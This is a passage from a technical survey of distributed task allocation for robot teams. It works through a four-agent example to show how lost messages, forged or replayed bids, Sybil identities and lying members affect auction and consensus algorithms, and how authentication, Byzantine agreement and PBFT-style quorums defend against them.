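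Bapat and colleagues compared the playbooks with ACBBA, PI, DHBA and a genetic algorithm, using five agents and 10 to 60 targets. Agents using the playbooks generally visited all the targets soonest when there were more than 30 targets and communication was very poor. The playbooks did worse with fewer targets or better links. An agent may start far from its assigned targets, and when there are few targets, the first trip takes up much of the mission. The playbooks were also rarely the fastest way for any one agent to learn that the mission was over, which matters if a commander is waiting for the news.

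The older methods failed when the agents started close together. The agents calculated similar scores, chose the same targets and received no rival bids, so the team could move as a group and do no better than one agent.

Like any replicated plan, a playbook can fail when agents have different inputs. For example, an agent that misses a new target may draw its slices differently from the others. Bapat and colleagues suggest that a system which switches between allocators could reserve a playbook for the worst conditions. But the agents have to switch together when they can't tell each other to. Switching at a time fixed before launch avoids this problem.

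### Freeing the tasks of silent agents

If messages are lost at random, a long silence is good evidence that something has happened to the sender. Silence is weaker evidence when communication is denied, because a jammer or a split network can cut off a healthy agent for the whole mission.

The heartbeats that agents use to detect failed teammates test a link in only one direction. A jammer close to agent B may block everything B receives while B's signals still get out, so agent A keeps hearing B's heartbeat even though B can't hear A. Each heartbeat should therefore list the agents its sender has heard from recently, which lets A see when B no longer hears A.

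Agents also need a rule for tasks claimed by an agent that has gone out of contact. *Message Expiration-Based Distributed Multi-Robot Task Management* (Gui, Latif and Parasuraman, 2022) gives every claim an expiry time. Its robots carry treasure from known sites to a collection point. Without expiry, if robot A claimed the only site and drove out of range, robot B would wait indefinitely for the site. With an expiry threshold of 400 time steps, B marks A as idle at step 401 and can take the site.

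B's entry is only a guess, so it has a priority of 0, while a report from A itself has a priority of 1. When the robots meet again, they keep the entry with the higher priority, or the later one if the priorities are equal. Without priorities, B's guess would overwrite A's last report because it is newer. If two robots are heading for the same site, the nearer one keeps it.

In simulations with five robots and short-range radios, expiry raised the average number of treasures collected from 71.4 to 78.0 when there were two sites. With five sites the gain was about one treasure, and with long-range radios there was none, as one would expect. The trials were small, and the conditions were favourable because each site held unlimited treasure, so a robot that took over too early still found something to collect. If a task needs doing only once, freeing it too early wastes the second agent's trip.

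### Choosing between duplicated and uncovered tasks

Suppose the team is following the best plan in the running example (A on task 2, B on 1, C on 3, D on 4) when B's messages stop arriving. The other three can leave task 1 to B or divide the tasks again, including task 1, among themselves.

| | B has crashed | B is cut off but still working |
|---|---|---|
| The others leave task 1 to B | 20 | 29 |
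| The others free task 1 and replan | 22 | 22 |

Replanning gains the team 2 points if B has crashed and loses it 7 if B hasn't, so the team should replan only if the probability of a crash is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. In general, if taking over a task gains the team G when the task's owner is gone and loses it L when the owner is still working, the team should take over when the probability that the owner is gone exceeds L / (G + L).

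That threshold determines how long to wait. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that B has crashed, and the network drops half of all heartbeats independently. After seven missed heartbeats in a row, the probability of a crash is 56 per cent, and after nine it is 84 per cent, so the others should replan after nine. If the same average loss comes in bursts, they should wait for fifty missed heartbeats. If a jammer is certainly blocking B, the probability stays at 1 per cent however long the silence lasts. Expiry times then provide no evidence of a crash, and setting one is a decision to accept duplicated tasks.

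B must likewise decide whether to keep working on its task. It can't find out whether the others have freed the task, but if everyone uses the same expiry rule, it knows when they will. If B stops shortly before then, with a margin for differences between clocks, no two agents do the task at once, but it may go undone if nobody is free to take it. If B carries on, the task gets done as long as B survives, but it may be done twice. The two generals argument shows that no rule can prevent both undone and duplicated work.

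The choice depends on how much harm comes from doing a task twice compared with not doing it. If an extra visit to a search sector counts as a loss of 1 point for the battery used, and missing someone there as a loss of 99, the others should take over as soon as the chance that B is gone passes 1 per cent, and B should carry on regardless. If the task is to spray a field with a chemical that ruins the crop at a double dose, B should stop at the expiry time and the others should not start before then. A team may have both kinds of task, so the designer should set the rule for each task before launch and store it with the task.

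Both sides have to follow the same rule. If B stops because it expects the others to take over, while they hold back because they expect B to continue, the task stays uncovered even though no agent has failed. Allowing only a majority of the team to reassign tasks prevents two halves from making conflicting changes, but a two–two split has no majority, so neither side could reassign tasks until the network recovered.

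## What forged and false bids do, and what authentication stops

A lost message leaves a gap in the receiver's winning-bid table, which a later message can fill. A forged or false bid puts a wrong number in the table, and under max-consensus, if that number is large enough, no honest agent's bid can replace it.

### How one invented bid spreads

Suppose that before bidding starts, an outsider sends the team in the running example a single message that bids 100 for task 1 in D's name. The agents use CBAA and cannot check who sent it.

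| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged bid | D 100 | none | none | none |
| Claims in round 1 | none | A 9, C 7 | B 6 | D 5 |
| Every table after round 1 | D 100 | A 9 | B 6 | D 5 |
| Claims in round 2 | none | none | none | none |

A gives up task 1, its best task, and takes task 2, and B takes task 3. C gets no task, because it loses task 2 to A, loses a tie with B on task 3 and loses task 4 to D. D never claimed task 1, so it does task 4. Nobody does task 1, and the total falls from 28 to 20. The result is the same if the forgery arrives after the team has settled, because A then drops task 1 and takes task 2 from C.

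A single message can carry a whole table, so the outsider can forge bids on several tasks at once. Forged bids on tasks 1 and 2 cut the total to 11. Forged bids on tasks 1, 2 and 3 cut it to 5, and forged bids on all four tasks cut it to 0.

Honest agents spread the forgery by passing it on. In the line A–B–C–D, an outsider whose signal reaches only A still affects D three rounds later, because B and C relay the bid. Repeating messages protects genuine bids from loss, but it helps a forged bid just as much.

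A forged bid of 11 does as much damage as one of 100, so limits on bids cannot catch every forgery. A forged low bid is harmless in CBAA. If someone sends a bid of 1 in A's name, every table keeps A's 10.

Averaging is not a safe alternative to max-consensus. One malicious agent can pull a team's average towards its own value by refusing to change that value, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022). But it has to keep refusing, while an attacker on max-consensus needs only one message.

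Even without forgery, noise can distort max-consensus. Agents that keep the largest of several inaccurate numbers tend to keep one that is too high, so the agreed value drifts upwards. If each copy is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the largest of three is too high seven times in eight. In *Analysis and Design of Robust Max Consensus for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2019), each agent estimates how fast the value is growing and corrects for it. This works because noise has a regular statistical pattern, which a forger does not have to follow.

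The proof that CBAA reaches at least half of the best total requires honest bids, so these results don't contradict it. The bids in the final table add up to 100 + 9 + 6 + 5 = 120, so the proof still holds for the recorded numbers, but the work is worth only 20. With forged bids on two tasks, the work is worth 11, less than half of the best possible 29.

CBBA can recover from this forgery as long as D keeps transmitting. When D's next list shows that D does not hold task 1, D's neighbours clear the entry. To keep the false entry in place, the outsider has to repeat the forgery after each of D's messages, or use the name of an agent that will never contradict it.

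### False releases, replays and invented identities

An outsider can also remove a genuine claim. Suppose it forges a release of task 1 in A's name, and B receives it just after losing that task to A. If A does not repeat its claim, B claims task 1 again while A keeps doing it. Nobody does task 3, and the total is 22, the same as if A's bid had never reached B. Lott and Honary's robots accept a release only if it matches the claim on record, which stops an old release from cancelling a stronger claim, but an outsider that has overheard A's bid can forge a release that matches.

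Even meaningless messages can waste time. The satellites in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* stop bidding after one iteration without an incoming message, or when they reach an iteration limit. If they count messages before checking them, an outsider can keep the satellites bidding until the limit by sending any message in every iteration.

A replayed message is a genuine old message sent again. For example, A might claim task 1 and then release it when its motor fails. The other three can still score 21, with B on task 1, C on task 2 and D on task 4. But if an outsider replays A's old bid of 10 for task 1, B takes task 3 instead and the total falls to 18.

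An attacker can also invent team members, which is called a Sybil attack. *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, by Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues, describes how a single agent does this by creating several credentials to control what the group decides. This adds little to an attack on CBAA, where one invented bid is enough to win. It matters more when a team defends itself by voting or by expelling members. If D joins under three extra names, it has four votes against the three of A, B and C. If the others expel one of its names, it can continue under the rest.

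An attacker can also stop a max-consensus auction from settling by continuing to bid for tasks it has lost. Mirzaei and Esposito (2014) found this with a formal check in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*.

### Bids that outlast the bidder

Wang, Hudack and Mou (2021), in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, describe an attack that CBBA cannot undo. A malicious agent joins the network, makes very high bids for every task and leaves. The other agents cannot beat the recorded bids, so they stop bidding. The false bids stay on record because the attacker never sends a new list to correct them, and the honest agents' tables all agree, so those agents have no reason to reset anything.

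Their remedy is the iterated auction-consensus algorithm (IACA), in which agents discard the old bids and start again every round. Each round has three steps.

1. Each agent makes a fresh list of bids. For a task it already holds, it bids that task's current score. For any other task, it bids the score of adding the task to the end of its bundle, or 0 if the bundle is full.
2. The agents exchange lists and keep the largest bid for each task, repeating this until all the lists match. The number of exchanges must be at least the diameter of the network.
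3. Each agent checks whether it still has the winning bid for every task in its bundle. If it has lost one, it releases that task and every later one. Otherwise, if it has room, it adds the best of the other tasks it has won.

An agent adds at most one task per round. In the running example, A has the highest bids for tasks 1 and 2 in round 1, and takes task 1. B takes task 3 and D takes task 4. In round 2, A has no room for another task and bids 0 for task 2, so C wins it with a bid of 7. The total is 28, the same as with CBAA. If an attacker bids 100 for every task in round 1 and then leaves, nobody gets a task in that round, but the team reaches 28 by the end of round 3. Under CBAA or CBBA, the total would stay at 0.

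Wang and colleagues simulated a malicious agent that joined at round 3 and left at round 8. CBBA's total reward was zero during the attack and remained zero after the attacker left. IACA's total reward stopped growing during the attack and began to rise again as soon as it ended. The simulation probably had four agents and 60 tasks, although the paper gives the number of tasks as four, which does not fit its own formula.

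The paper reports that IACA's total stayed level during the attack, which does not match its printed rule. Under that rule, the agents would release every task on which the attacker outbid them, and the total would fall to zero. The recovery does follow from the rule, since the old bids disappear. But a designer should not count on the team keeping its tasks during an attack.

IACA's restarts had little effect on quality. In tests with 20 agents that could all hear each other, its total reward was between 99.8 and 100.15 per cent of CBBA's. IACA also needed less calculation. To fill a bundle of L tasks from a list of m, a CBBA agent calculates L(L + 1)(3m + 2 − 2L)/6 scores, because it tries every task at every position in its path. For 35 tasks and bundles of five, that is 485 scores, even if the agent builds its bundle only once. An IACA agent calculates 35 scores per round and needs at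 least five rounds, so it calculates at least 175 scores.

IACA needed fewer message exchanges than CBBA when the tasks took up only a small part of the team's capacity, but CBBA needed slightly fewer when there were many tasks and the bundles were long. These counts ignore message length. IACA messages are shorter because they need no timestamps, and in the running example each contains eight numbers, compared with twelve for CBBA.

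IACA needs the agents to work in synchronous rounds, which is difficult for teams with slow members or unreliable links. It also protects the team only after the attacker leaves. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker that keeps broadcasting exposes itself, but the algorithm has no step for identifying or excluding it. If the attacker uses D's name, the others will suspect D. An attacker that bids 11 for task 1 in every round may look like a good bidder, and the team scores 8 points less for as long as the attacker stays.

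A designer who only wants to clear out a departed attacker's bids could instead make CBBA claims expire, as claims do in Gui and colleagues' treasure-collecting team. The attacker's bids would remain until then.

### Proving who made a bid

Authentication lets a receiver check where a message came from and reject a forgery before recording it. A system needs several safeguards because each one stops a different attack.

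| Safeguard | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Message code made with one team-wide key | Outsiders inventing or altering messages | Members writing in each other's names |
| Bidder's signature on every bid | Other agents inventing or altering that bid | Someone replaying the signed bid |
| Sequence numbers and time limits | Replays and long-delayed messages | New messages made with a stolen key |
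| Fixed member list | Invented identities | Misuse of a listed identity |
| Comparison of radio signals | Several identities sharing one transmitter | An attacker with several transmitters |

A message authentication code is a short tag calculated from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key recalculates the tag and discards the message if the result doesn't match the tag it received. In the running example, the agents would discard the outsider's bid of 100 and the total would stay at 28. If the outsider alters a genuine bid on its way, the receiver discards that too, so the alteration does no more harm than a lost message.

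Any agent that can check such a tag can also make one. If the whole team shares a key, B can send a bid of 100 in D's name and everyone will accept it. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. D signs with a private key that only D has, and the others check the signature with D's public key, which cannot make new signatures.

*SUPERMAN* (Hurley-Smith, Wetherall and Adekunle, 2017) presents a security system for mobile wireless networks and calculates the overhead it adds to CBBA traffic. Each pair of members that communicates directly has its own keys, but all members share one broadcast key. A receiver can therefore verify only that a broadcast bid came from some member, not which one.

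In simulations with 18 agents, SUPERMAN added 30.6 kilobytes to 1.5 megabytes of CBBA data for 50 tasks, or about 2 per cent. IPsec, a standard system for securing internet traffic, added 4.5 per cent. With one task, SUPERMAN added 7.6 kilobytes to 15.9 kilobytes, or about 48 per cent, because even a short message needs a header and a tag. The simulations assumed that every packet arrived. In Hurley-Smith and colleagues' formula, the extra data is inversely proportional to the probability of delivery, so it doubles when half of all packets are lost.

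When agents relay bids, each bid must carry the original bidder's signature. Lott and Honary's robots, for example, may forward an update they learned from a peer. If C sends a table containing "D bids 100 for task 1", C's signature on the packet proves only that C sent the table, not that D made the bid.

Releases also need signatures. Under CBBA's rules, B can get A to clear C's claim by listing no winner and saying it has more recent information about C. With signatures, A can ignore B's message unless B also forwards C's signed release.

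Ed25519, a common type of signature, uses 64 bytes, so a full table for 50 tasks could need 3,200 bytes of signatures, compared with SUPERMAN's single 20-byte tag per packet. Sending only changed entries saves space but makes the table slower to recover from lost messages.

Some teams allow one agent to bid on another's behalf. Guillet, Grand and Lesire describe a version of CBBA that does this, allowing anything from fully decentralised to fully human control. A rule that only D may sign D's bids would block this. D could instead sign a permission naming the agents allowed to bid for it, which the others would check along with the bid.

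### Rejecting old messages

A signature remains valid when someone replays the message, so each signed message also needs a sequence number. The receiver remembers the highest number it has accepted from each member and rejects any message whose number is not higher.

On an unreliable network, this rule can make agents reject genuine messages. Suppose A claims task 1 in message 7 and task 2 in message 8. If message 8 reaches B first, B rejects message 7 because its number is lower, and never learns of the first claim. A can avoid this by numbering the messages for each task separately, or by sending its whole set of claims in every message. A also has to save its latest number before restarting, or the others will reject its new messages as old.

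Sequence numbers do not stop an outsider from delaying a message. A jammer can prevent B from receiving A's message 8, record it, and transmit it ten minutes later. B has not seen that number before, so it accepts the message. To prevent this, messages also need a signed timestamp and a maximum age, so the agents' clocks must roughly agree. SUPERMAN puts a timestamp in every packet header.

The maximum age of a bid has to allow for the delays the team expects. If it is shorter than the time a bid takes to cross the network, agents far from the bidder will reject genuine bids.

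### Deciding who is a member

A signature proves which key signed a message, but an attacker can create as many keys as it likes, so the team needs a list of valid keys. If the team's membership does not change, the designer can install the four public keys on A, B, C and D before launch, and the agents can ignore messages from anyone else.

SUPERMAN uses certificates for teams whose membership changes, such as a fleet of drones that replaces members with flat batteries. A trusted authority issues each agent a certificate before deployment and does not need to be in the field. A newcomer broadcasts a request containing a public value. An existing member replies with its own public value, and each combines the other's value with its own secret to calculate their shared keys. The two then exchange certificates and check that the authority issued them. If the checks pass, the newcomer receives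 the team's broadcast key.

Setting up these links takes time. Securing every pair in a simulated network of 15 agents took 1,407 transmissions, including relays, so it is better to do this before launch where possible. Admitting agents in the field is also risky. Hurley-Smith and colleagues warn that a compromised agent with the power to authenticate others can admit malicious agents and may shut out legitimate ones.

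Zhao and colleagues limit the influence of invented identities without a central authority. Their robots deposit scarce digital tokens with each report, and the deposits determine the weight of their votes. Creating ten identities gives a robot no more tokens, so it gains no voting weight. The system relies on attackers never controlling more than a third of the tokens. It also shares the losing voters' deposits equally among the winning reports, which seems to leave a loophole. A robot that splits its tokens between ten identities and votes with the majority could collect ten shares. Zhao and colleagues tested whether robots could use the method to agree on where food sources are, not to allocate tasks.

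Agents can also use radio signals to spot invented identities. Messages from different positions usually arrive from different directions and reflect off different surfaces, so if D, E and F always produce nearly the same pattern, they may be one robot using three names. The evidence is noisy because two genuine robots side by side can look alike, so an agent has to combine many observations. If each observation is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of 9 independent observations is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

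*Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) studies how agents can use noisy trust observations of this kind when they average their values. In simulations, more malicious agents pulled the result further from the true average. When the agents waited 100 steps before averaging, the effect was small even with 30 malicious agents.

An attacker can make detection harder by misbehaving only some of the time. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* (2024) gives a detection method for this case, and its probability of misjudging a neighbour falls geometrically towards zero. The paper leaves attackers that strategically choose when to misbehave to future work. Such attackers are especially dangerous in max-consensus, where accepting one false bid is enough to corrupt the result.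 A team that relies on this kind of detection should judge its neighbours before it accepts their bids.

### Signed lies and stolen keys

None of these safeguards stops a genuine member from lying. D can sign a bid of 100 for task 1 as easily as a bid of 2, and the message passes every check. As with D's false bid of 12 earlier, the total is 21 if D does the task and 19 if D does nothing.

The limit applies to any calculation based on private values, and an agent's score for a task is often a private value. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* points out that a malicious member can change its own starting value, follow the rest of the protocol exactly and never be detected.

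Signatures can still help the team afterwards. If D signs a bid of 100 and does work worth 2, the others can prove that D made the bid. If D sends B one signed claim and C a conflicting one, B and C can prove that it equivocated once they compare the messages. Messages protected by a shared broadcast key give no such proof, because any member could have made them. The honest agents need a further protocol to agree on one account despite D.

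Authentication also fails if an attacker steals D's key, for example by capturing the robot and copying its memory. The attacker can then sign bids as D. If the attacker numbers its first message 1,000,000, the others will reject D's own messages as old. Two different messages with the same number would show that something is wrong, but not which one came from the real D. The team has to revoke the key, and any agent that misses the revocation will keep accepting the attacker's bids. If the team shares a broadcast key, it must also send every remaining member a new one, which a jammer can delay.

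## Reaching agreement when some agents lie

A signature proves that D sent a message, but D can sign different messages for different agents. This does the most harm in replicated planning, where every agent needs the same inputs. Suppose each agent in the running example sends its row of scores to the other three. D tells A that its score for task 2 is 20, but tells B and C the true score, 3.

| Agent | D's score for task 2, as heard | Best plan on that table | Task the agent does |
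|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | A on 1, B on 3, C on 4, D on 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | A on 2, B on 1, C on 3, D on 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | A on 2, B on 1, C on 3, D on 4 | 3 |

A and B both do task 1 and nobody does task 2. The total is 21 if D does task 4 and 16 if D does nothing. Every message arrived and was authentic.

Voting on the finished plans does not solve the problem. A backs one plan, and B and C back the other. D can tell A that it votes for A's plan and tell B and C that it votes for theirs. A then counts two votes for each plan, while B and C count three to one for their own. If the team's tie rule favours A's plan, A follows it. If the tie rule favours the other plan, D can instead send 20 to both A and B, and 3 to C, so that C sees the tie and follows the wrong plan.

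Few robot teams have any defence against members that lie. In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined 34 published protocols for robot teams and found that compromised robots could mislead the others in every one, by reporting false information, sending conflicting messages to different robots, or both.

### The Byzantine generals problem

The theory comes from work at the research institute SRI on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. Its designers first assumed that simple majority voting among processors would deal with a faulty one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that it does not, and defined what the processors need instead, which they called interactive consistency. Each honest agent ends up with a list of values, one for each agent, such that:

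- all honest agents have exactly the same list, and
- the entry for an honest agent is the value that agent really holds.

The entry for a lying agent can be anything, as long as every honest agent records the same thing. The procedure also doesn't have to reveal who lied.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, restated the problem in terms of an army. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenant generals, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A team gets interactive consistency by solving this problem once for each agent, with that agent as the commander and its row of scores as the order.

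### One round of relaying

Pease and colleagues' solution can be applied to task allocation. With four agents and at most one liar, it needs two rounds of messages.

1. Each agent sends its row of scores to the other three.
2. Each agent tells the others which rows it received and from whom.
3. Each agent now has three reports of every other agent's row, one direct and two relayed. It keeps the row that at least two reports agree on. If no two agree, it leaves the row blank, and the planner treats a blank row as zeros.
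4. Each agent runs the same planner on the resulting table and does its own task.

| Agent | Direct from D | Relayed reports | Value recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 from B, 3 from C | 3 |
| B | 3 | 20 from A, 3 from C | 3 |
| C | 3 | 20 from A, 3 from B | 3 |

All three honest agents now calculate that the plan is worth 29. If D reports 20 to A, 12 to B and 3 to C, all three end up with the same conflicting reports and leave D's row blank. The plan still assigns A to task 2, B to task 1, C to task 3 and D to task 4, and it scores 24 even if D does nothing.

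Lamport and colleagues also allow agents to take the median of the reports instead of the majority. This works well when an honest sensor's reading changes while the others are collecting it, because the median always lies within the range of the readings. It works less well for scores. In the example with three stories, everyone would record 12 as D's score for task 2 and give D the task.

The agents reach agreement without all of them learning who lied. At most one agent lies, and B and C both contradict D's message to A, so A knows that D lied. B and C can't tell whether D sent A the 20 or A invented it, so the team can't expel D on this evidence unless its members also trust A.

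Relaying triples the number of messages to 36. The first round takes 12, and the second adds 24 because each agent passes on each of three rows to two agents. Agents can put the two rows for the same listener in one message, which reduces the total to 24 but makes the second-round messages longer.

The relay round is still needed with radio, even though one broadcast can reach everyone, because listeners may receive different values from the same sender. Lamport and colleagues pointed out a similar problem with having all processors read the same wire, since a faulty unit can send a marginal signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. A lying robot can also use a directional antenna, or repeat its broadcast with a different number when one listener is out of range.

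### Why three agents cannot handle one liar

Suppose C is missing and only A, B and D remain. D tells A 20, and B tells A that D said 3. There are two possible explanations:

- D is honest, its score really is 20, and B is lying. A must then record 20, because honest agents' values have to survive.
- D told B something different, and B is honest.

A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must record 20 in both. Similarly, B receives 3 from D and 20 from A, and it can't rule out that D is honest and A is lying, so it must record 3. When D is the liar, A and B end up with different tables.

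More rounds don't help, because D can keep telling A that B is lying and telling B that A is. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, since they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues prove rigorously that no number of rounds is enough.

The same limit applies to larger teams. If six agents could handle two liars, three agents could each play the parts of two of the six and so handle one liar, which is impossible. In general, a team without signatures needs at least 3f + 1 agents to handle f liars. Four to six agents can handle one liar, seven to nine can handle two, and ten can handle three.

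Settling for approximate agreement does not reduce the number of agents needed. Lamport and colleagues show that if three generals, one of them a traitor, could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack, which is impossible. The commander would order 1:00 to mean attack and 2:00 to mean retreat, and a lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other what he had decided. Approximate agreement would be little use to a planner anyway, because a small difference near a switching point changes the plan.

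### Links, rounds and messages

The four-agent procedure assumes that every agent can reach every other directly. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) shows how connected the network must be when some agents lack direct links. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it. Agreement with f lying agents is possible only if the connectivity is at least 2f + 1 and f is less than a third of the team.

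The ring of A, B, C and D has a connectivity of 2, which is too low to tolerate even one liar. A's row reaches C only through B and D, so if B changes the row, C receives two versions and cannot tell which is correct. With three separate paths and one liar, two copies would arrive intact and outnumber the altered one. In a team of four, a connectivity of 3 means that every pair is in direct contact. In a team of seven with two liars, each agent needs direct contact with at least five of the other six.

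Relayed messages must also list the agents they passed through, but a lying relay would leave out its own name. In Dolev's method, each relay adds the name of the neighbour that sent it the message, so the next honest agent on the path records the liar's name.

These conditions apply to links that work in both directions. For networks with one-way links, Tseng and Vaidya (2012) found in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that n must still be at least 3f + 1, but that the connectivity condition is no longer necessary.

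Each additional liar also requires another round of messages. Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that any solution for f liars needs chains of up to f + 1 messages, so two liars require three rounds and three require four. Because agents relay what others have relayed, the number of messages grows much faster than the team.

| Agents | Liars tolerated | Sending rows once | Relaying each report separately | One combined message per link per round |
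|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 7 | 2 | 42 | 1,092 | 126 |
| 10 | 3 | 90 | 36,090 | 360 |

Combining messages saves headers and radio slots, but the combined messages still carry all the relayed reports. A team of ten on a slow radio probably can't use this method.

### What signatures change

If D signs its row, A can no longer invent a row in D's name, so the argument that three agents can't handle one liar no longer applies. Suppose D sends A a signed 20 and B a signed 3. Once A and B compare these values, they both know that D lied and leave D's row blank.

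Lamport and colleagues extend this to any number of liars in a team of any size. For f + 1 rounds, each agent signs any row it has not seen before and passes it on. A row that arrives in the last round carries the signatures of D and f others. If D is lying, at most f − 1 of the others are, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent the row to everyone. No honest agent therefore ends up with a row that another honest agent lacks. The number of rounds stays the same, but the team needs fewer members.

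With signatures, agreement also needs fewer links, because the honest agents only have to be connected to one another. Removing any one agent from the ring leaves the other three in a line, so the ring can handle one liar, in three rounds instead of two. In the line A–B–C–D, the team can handle a lying D but not a lying B, which cuts A off from C and D.

Lamport later wrote, in a note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f liars when messages are signed. A system needs that many if somebody takes a majority vote on the agents' outputs, because the honest agents have to outnumber the liars. In replicated planning each agent acts on its own output, so nobody takes that vote, and the result that signed messages allow agreement in teams of any size still applies.

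### When messages have no reliable time limit

All of these procedures work in rounds, and an agent must know when a round is over. According to Lamport and colleagues, an agent that started at T should wait until T + k(μ + τ) for a message that has passed through k senders, where μ is the most seconds a message can take to prepare and deliver, and τ is the most seconds by which clocks can differ. If μ is 0.2 and τ is 0.05, the first round ends 0.25 seconds after T and the second ends 0.5 seconds after T.

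A late message then counts as missing, which can break the agreement. Suppose D tells A and B 20 and tells C 3. If all relays arrive, everyone records 20. If B's relay to A is late, A has only a 20 and a 3, so it leaves D's row blank and takes task 2. B and C record 20 and take tasks 3 and 4. Nobody does task 1, and the total is 19. When messages are unsigned, Lamport and colleagues count a failed link as a failed agent, so this example has two failures, D and the late link, and four agents can handle only one.

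A jammer can cause such delays on purpose. Castro and Liskov (2002) warn in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* that it is dangerous to let correctness depend on time limits, because delaying an honest machine is usually easier than taking control of it.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that without any time limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may stop. This holds even if no agent lies and every message to a working agent eventually arrives. Unlike the two generals, who fail because messages can be lost, these agents may never decide because they cannot tell a stopped agent from a slow one.

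The proof follows undecided states, from which the protocol could still end in either of two answers, such as including D's row or leaving it out.

- Some starting state must be undecided. Otherwise, line up the starting states so that neighbours differ in one agent's input. Somewhere a state that always ends in "yes" sits next to one that always ends in "no". If the agent whose input differs stops before sending anything, the others can't tell the two states apart, yet they have to reach different answers.
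- From any undecided state, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves the team undecided.

If the network repeats this forever, it delivers every message but the team never decides. This requires message timing that is very unlucky or chosen with detailed knowledge of what the agents are doing. The theorem doesn't imply that agents will disagree, and it allows protocols that make random choices and finish with probability 1.

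In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) consider a model in which, in one version, messages may be late or lost for an unknown period, after which they arrive within a time limit. Honest agents must never disagree, even while messages are late or lost, and must reach a decision once messages arrive on time. The table gives the smallest team that can handle f failures.

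| Failure | Time limit always holds | Time limit holds eventually | Never any time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any size | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Any size | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

Signatures therefore no longer reduce the number of agents needed once the time limit is unreliable. Castro and Liskov explain that an agent can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the other f may never come. But those f agents may be honest and slow, in which case f of the agents that did reply may be liars.

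Agreement protocols therefore use quorums, sets of agents large enough to act for the whole team. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) states that, in general, any two quorums must share an honest member, and some quorum must contain no faulty member. With four agents and one liar, only a quorum of three meets both conditions. If two were enough, the liar, D, could settle on one plan with A and another with B. If the team needed all four, D could block every decision by staying silent. With five agents and one liar, the quorum rises to four.

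### PBFT applied to the four agents

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, keeps several copies of a service consistent by making them process the same requests in the same order. For task allocation, the request would be a table of scores. With A as the leader, the exchange would run as follows.

1. Each agent signs its row and sends it to the other three.
2. A combines the rows into one table, gives the table a number and sends it to B, C and D.
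3. Each of them checks the signatures. If it has not already accepted a different table with that number, it sends a hash of this one to all the others.
4. An agent that knows of three agents backing the same table, counting itself and A, tells everyone that it is ready to commit.
5. An agent with three commit messages, including its own, runs the planner and starts its task.

This takes 36 messages, the same as relaying separate reports, but its correctness doesn't depend on a time limit. Two different tables can't both get three backers, because an honest agent would have had to back both. If A sends everyone a different table, no table gets three backers, the others time out, and B takes over as leader. B first asks what the others had already backed, and the extra commit step makes it possible for a table that one agent has acted on to survive the change of leader.

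Part of interactive consistency is lost, however. A has to go ahead with three of the four rows, because D may never send its row. The missing row may belong to an honest agent that was slow. If it is B's, the planner treats it as zeros and puts A on task 1, C on task 2 and D on task 4, which leaves task 3 for B. If B receives the plan, the total is 28, only one point lower than it would be with B's row. The loss would be larger if B were the only agent able to do some task.

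Castro and Liskov's tests show that PBFT can run on ordinary computers with little slowdown. Their replicated file service ran between 2 per cent faster and 24 per cent slower than standard unreplicated versions. The tests used fixed servers, though, and a moving team has no such stable network. Gandhi and colleagues argue that PBFT is a poor fit for robots, because links keep changing and a robot's control loop can't wait for distant copies to agree. But they are objecting to replicating each robot's controller. Agreeing on tasks every minute or so is less demanding, because a robot that loses contact can carry on with its current task.

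A protocol can use steps like PBFT's without protecting against agents that lie. *SWARM+* (2026), a design for sharing computing jobs among agents, has three phases inspired by PBFT but assumes that agents may crash and never lie. The stated fault model and the size of the quorum help show whether such a system can tolerate lying agents.

The limit of f liars also assumes that agents fail independently. Castro and Liskov point out that replication helps little when one cause, such as a software error present in every copy, can make many copies fail together. Robots in a team often run identical code, so a sign error in the scoring program would make all four agents Byzantine at once. Running different software on different robots would reduce this risk, but replicated planners must give identical answers, so the variety has to be in the scoring, the sensors or the operating system.

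### Identical inputs can still be false

Suppose D tells everyone that its score for task 2 is 20. All the relayed reports match, so everyone records 20, and every planner puts A on task 1, B on 3, C on 4 and D on 2. If D then does nothing, the total is 20. If D had reported its true scores and done nothing, the total would have been 24, so the lie lowers the total by four. Any reported score above 9 would have given D the task.

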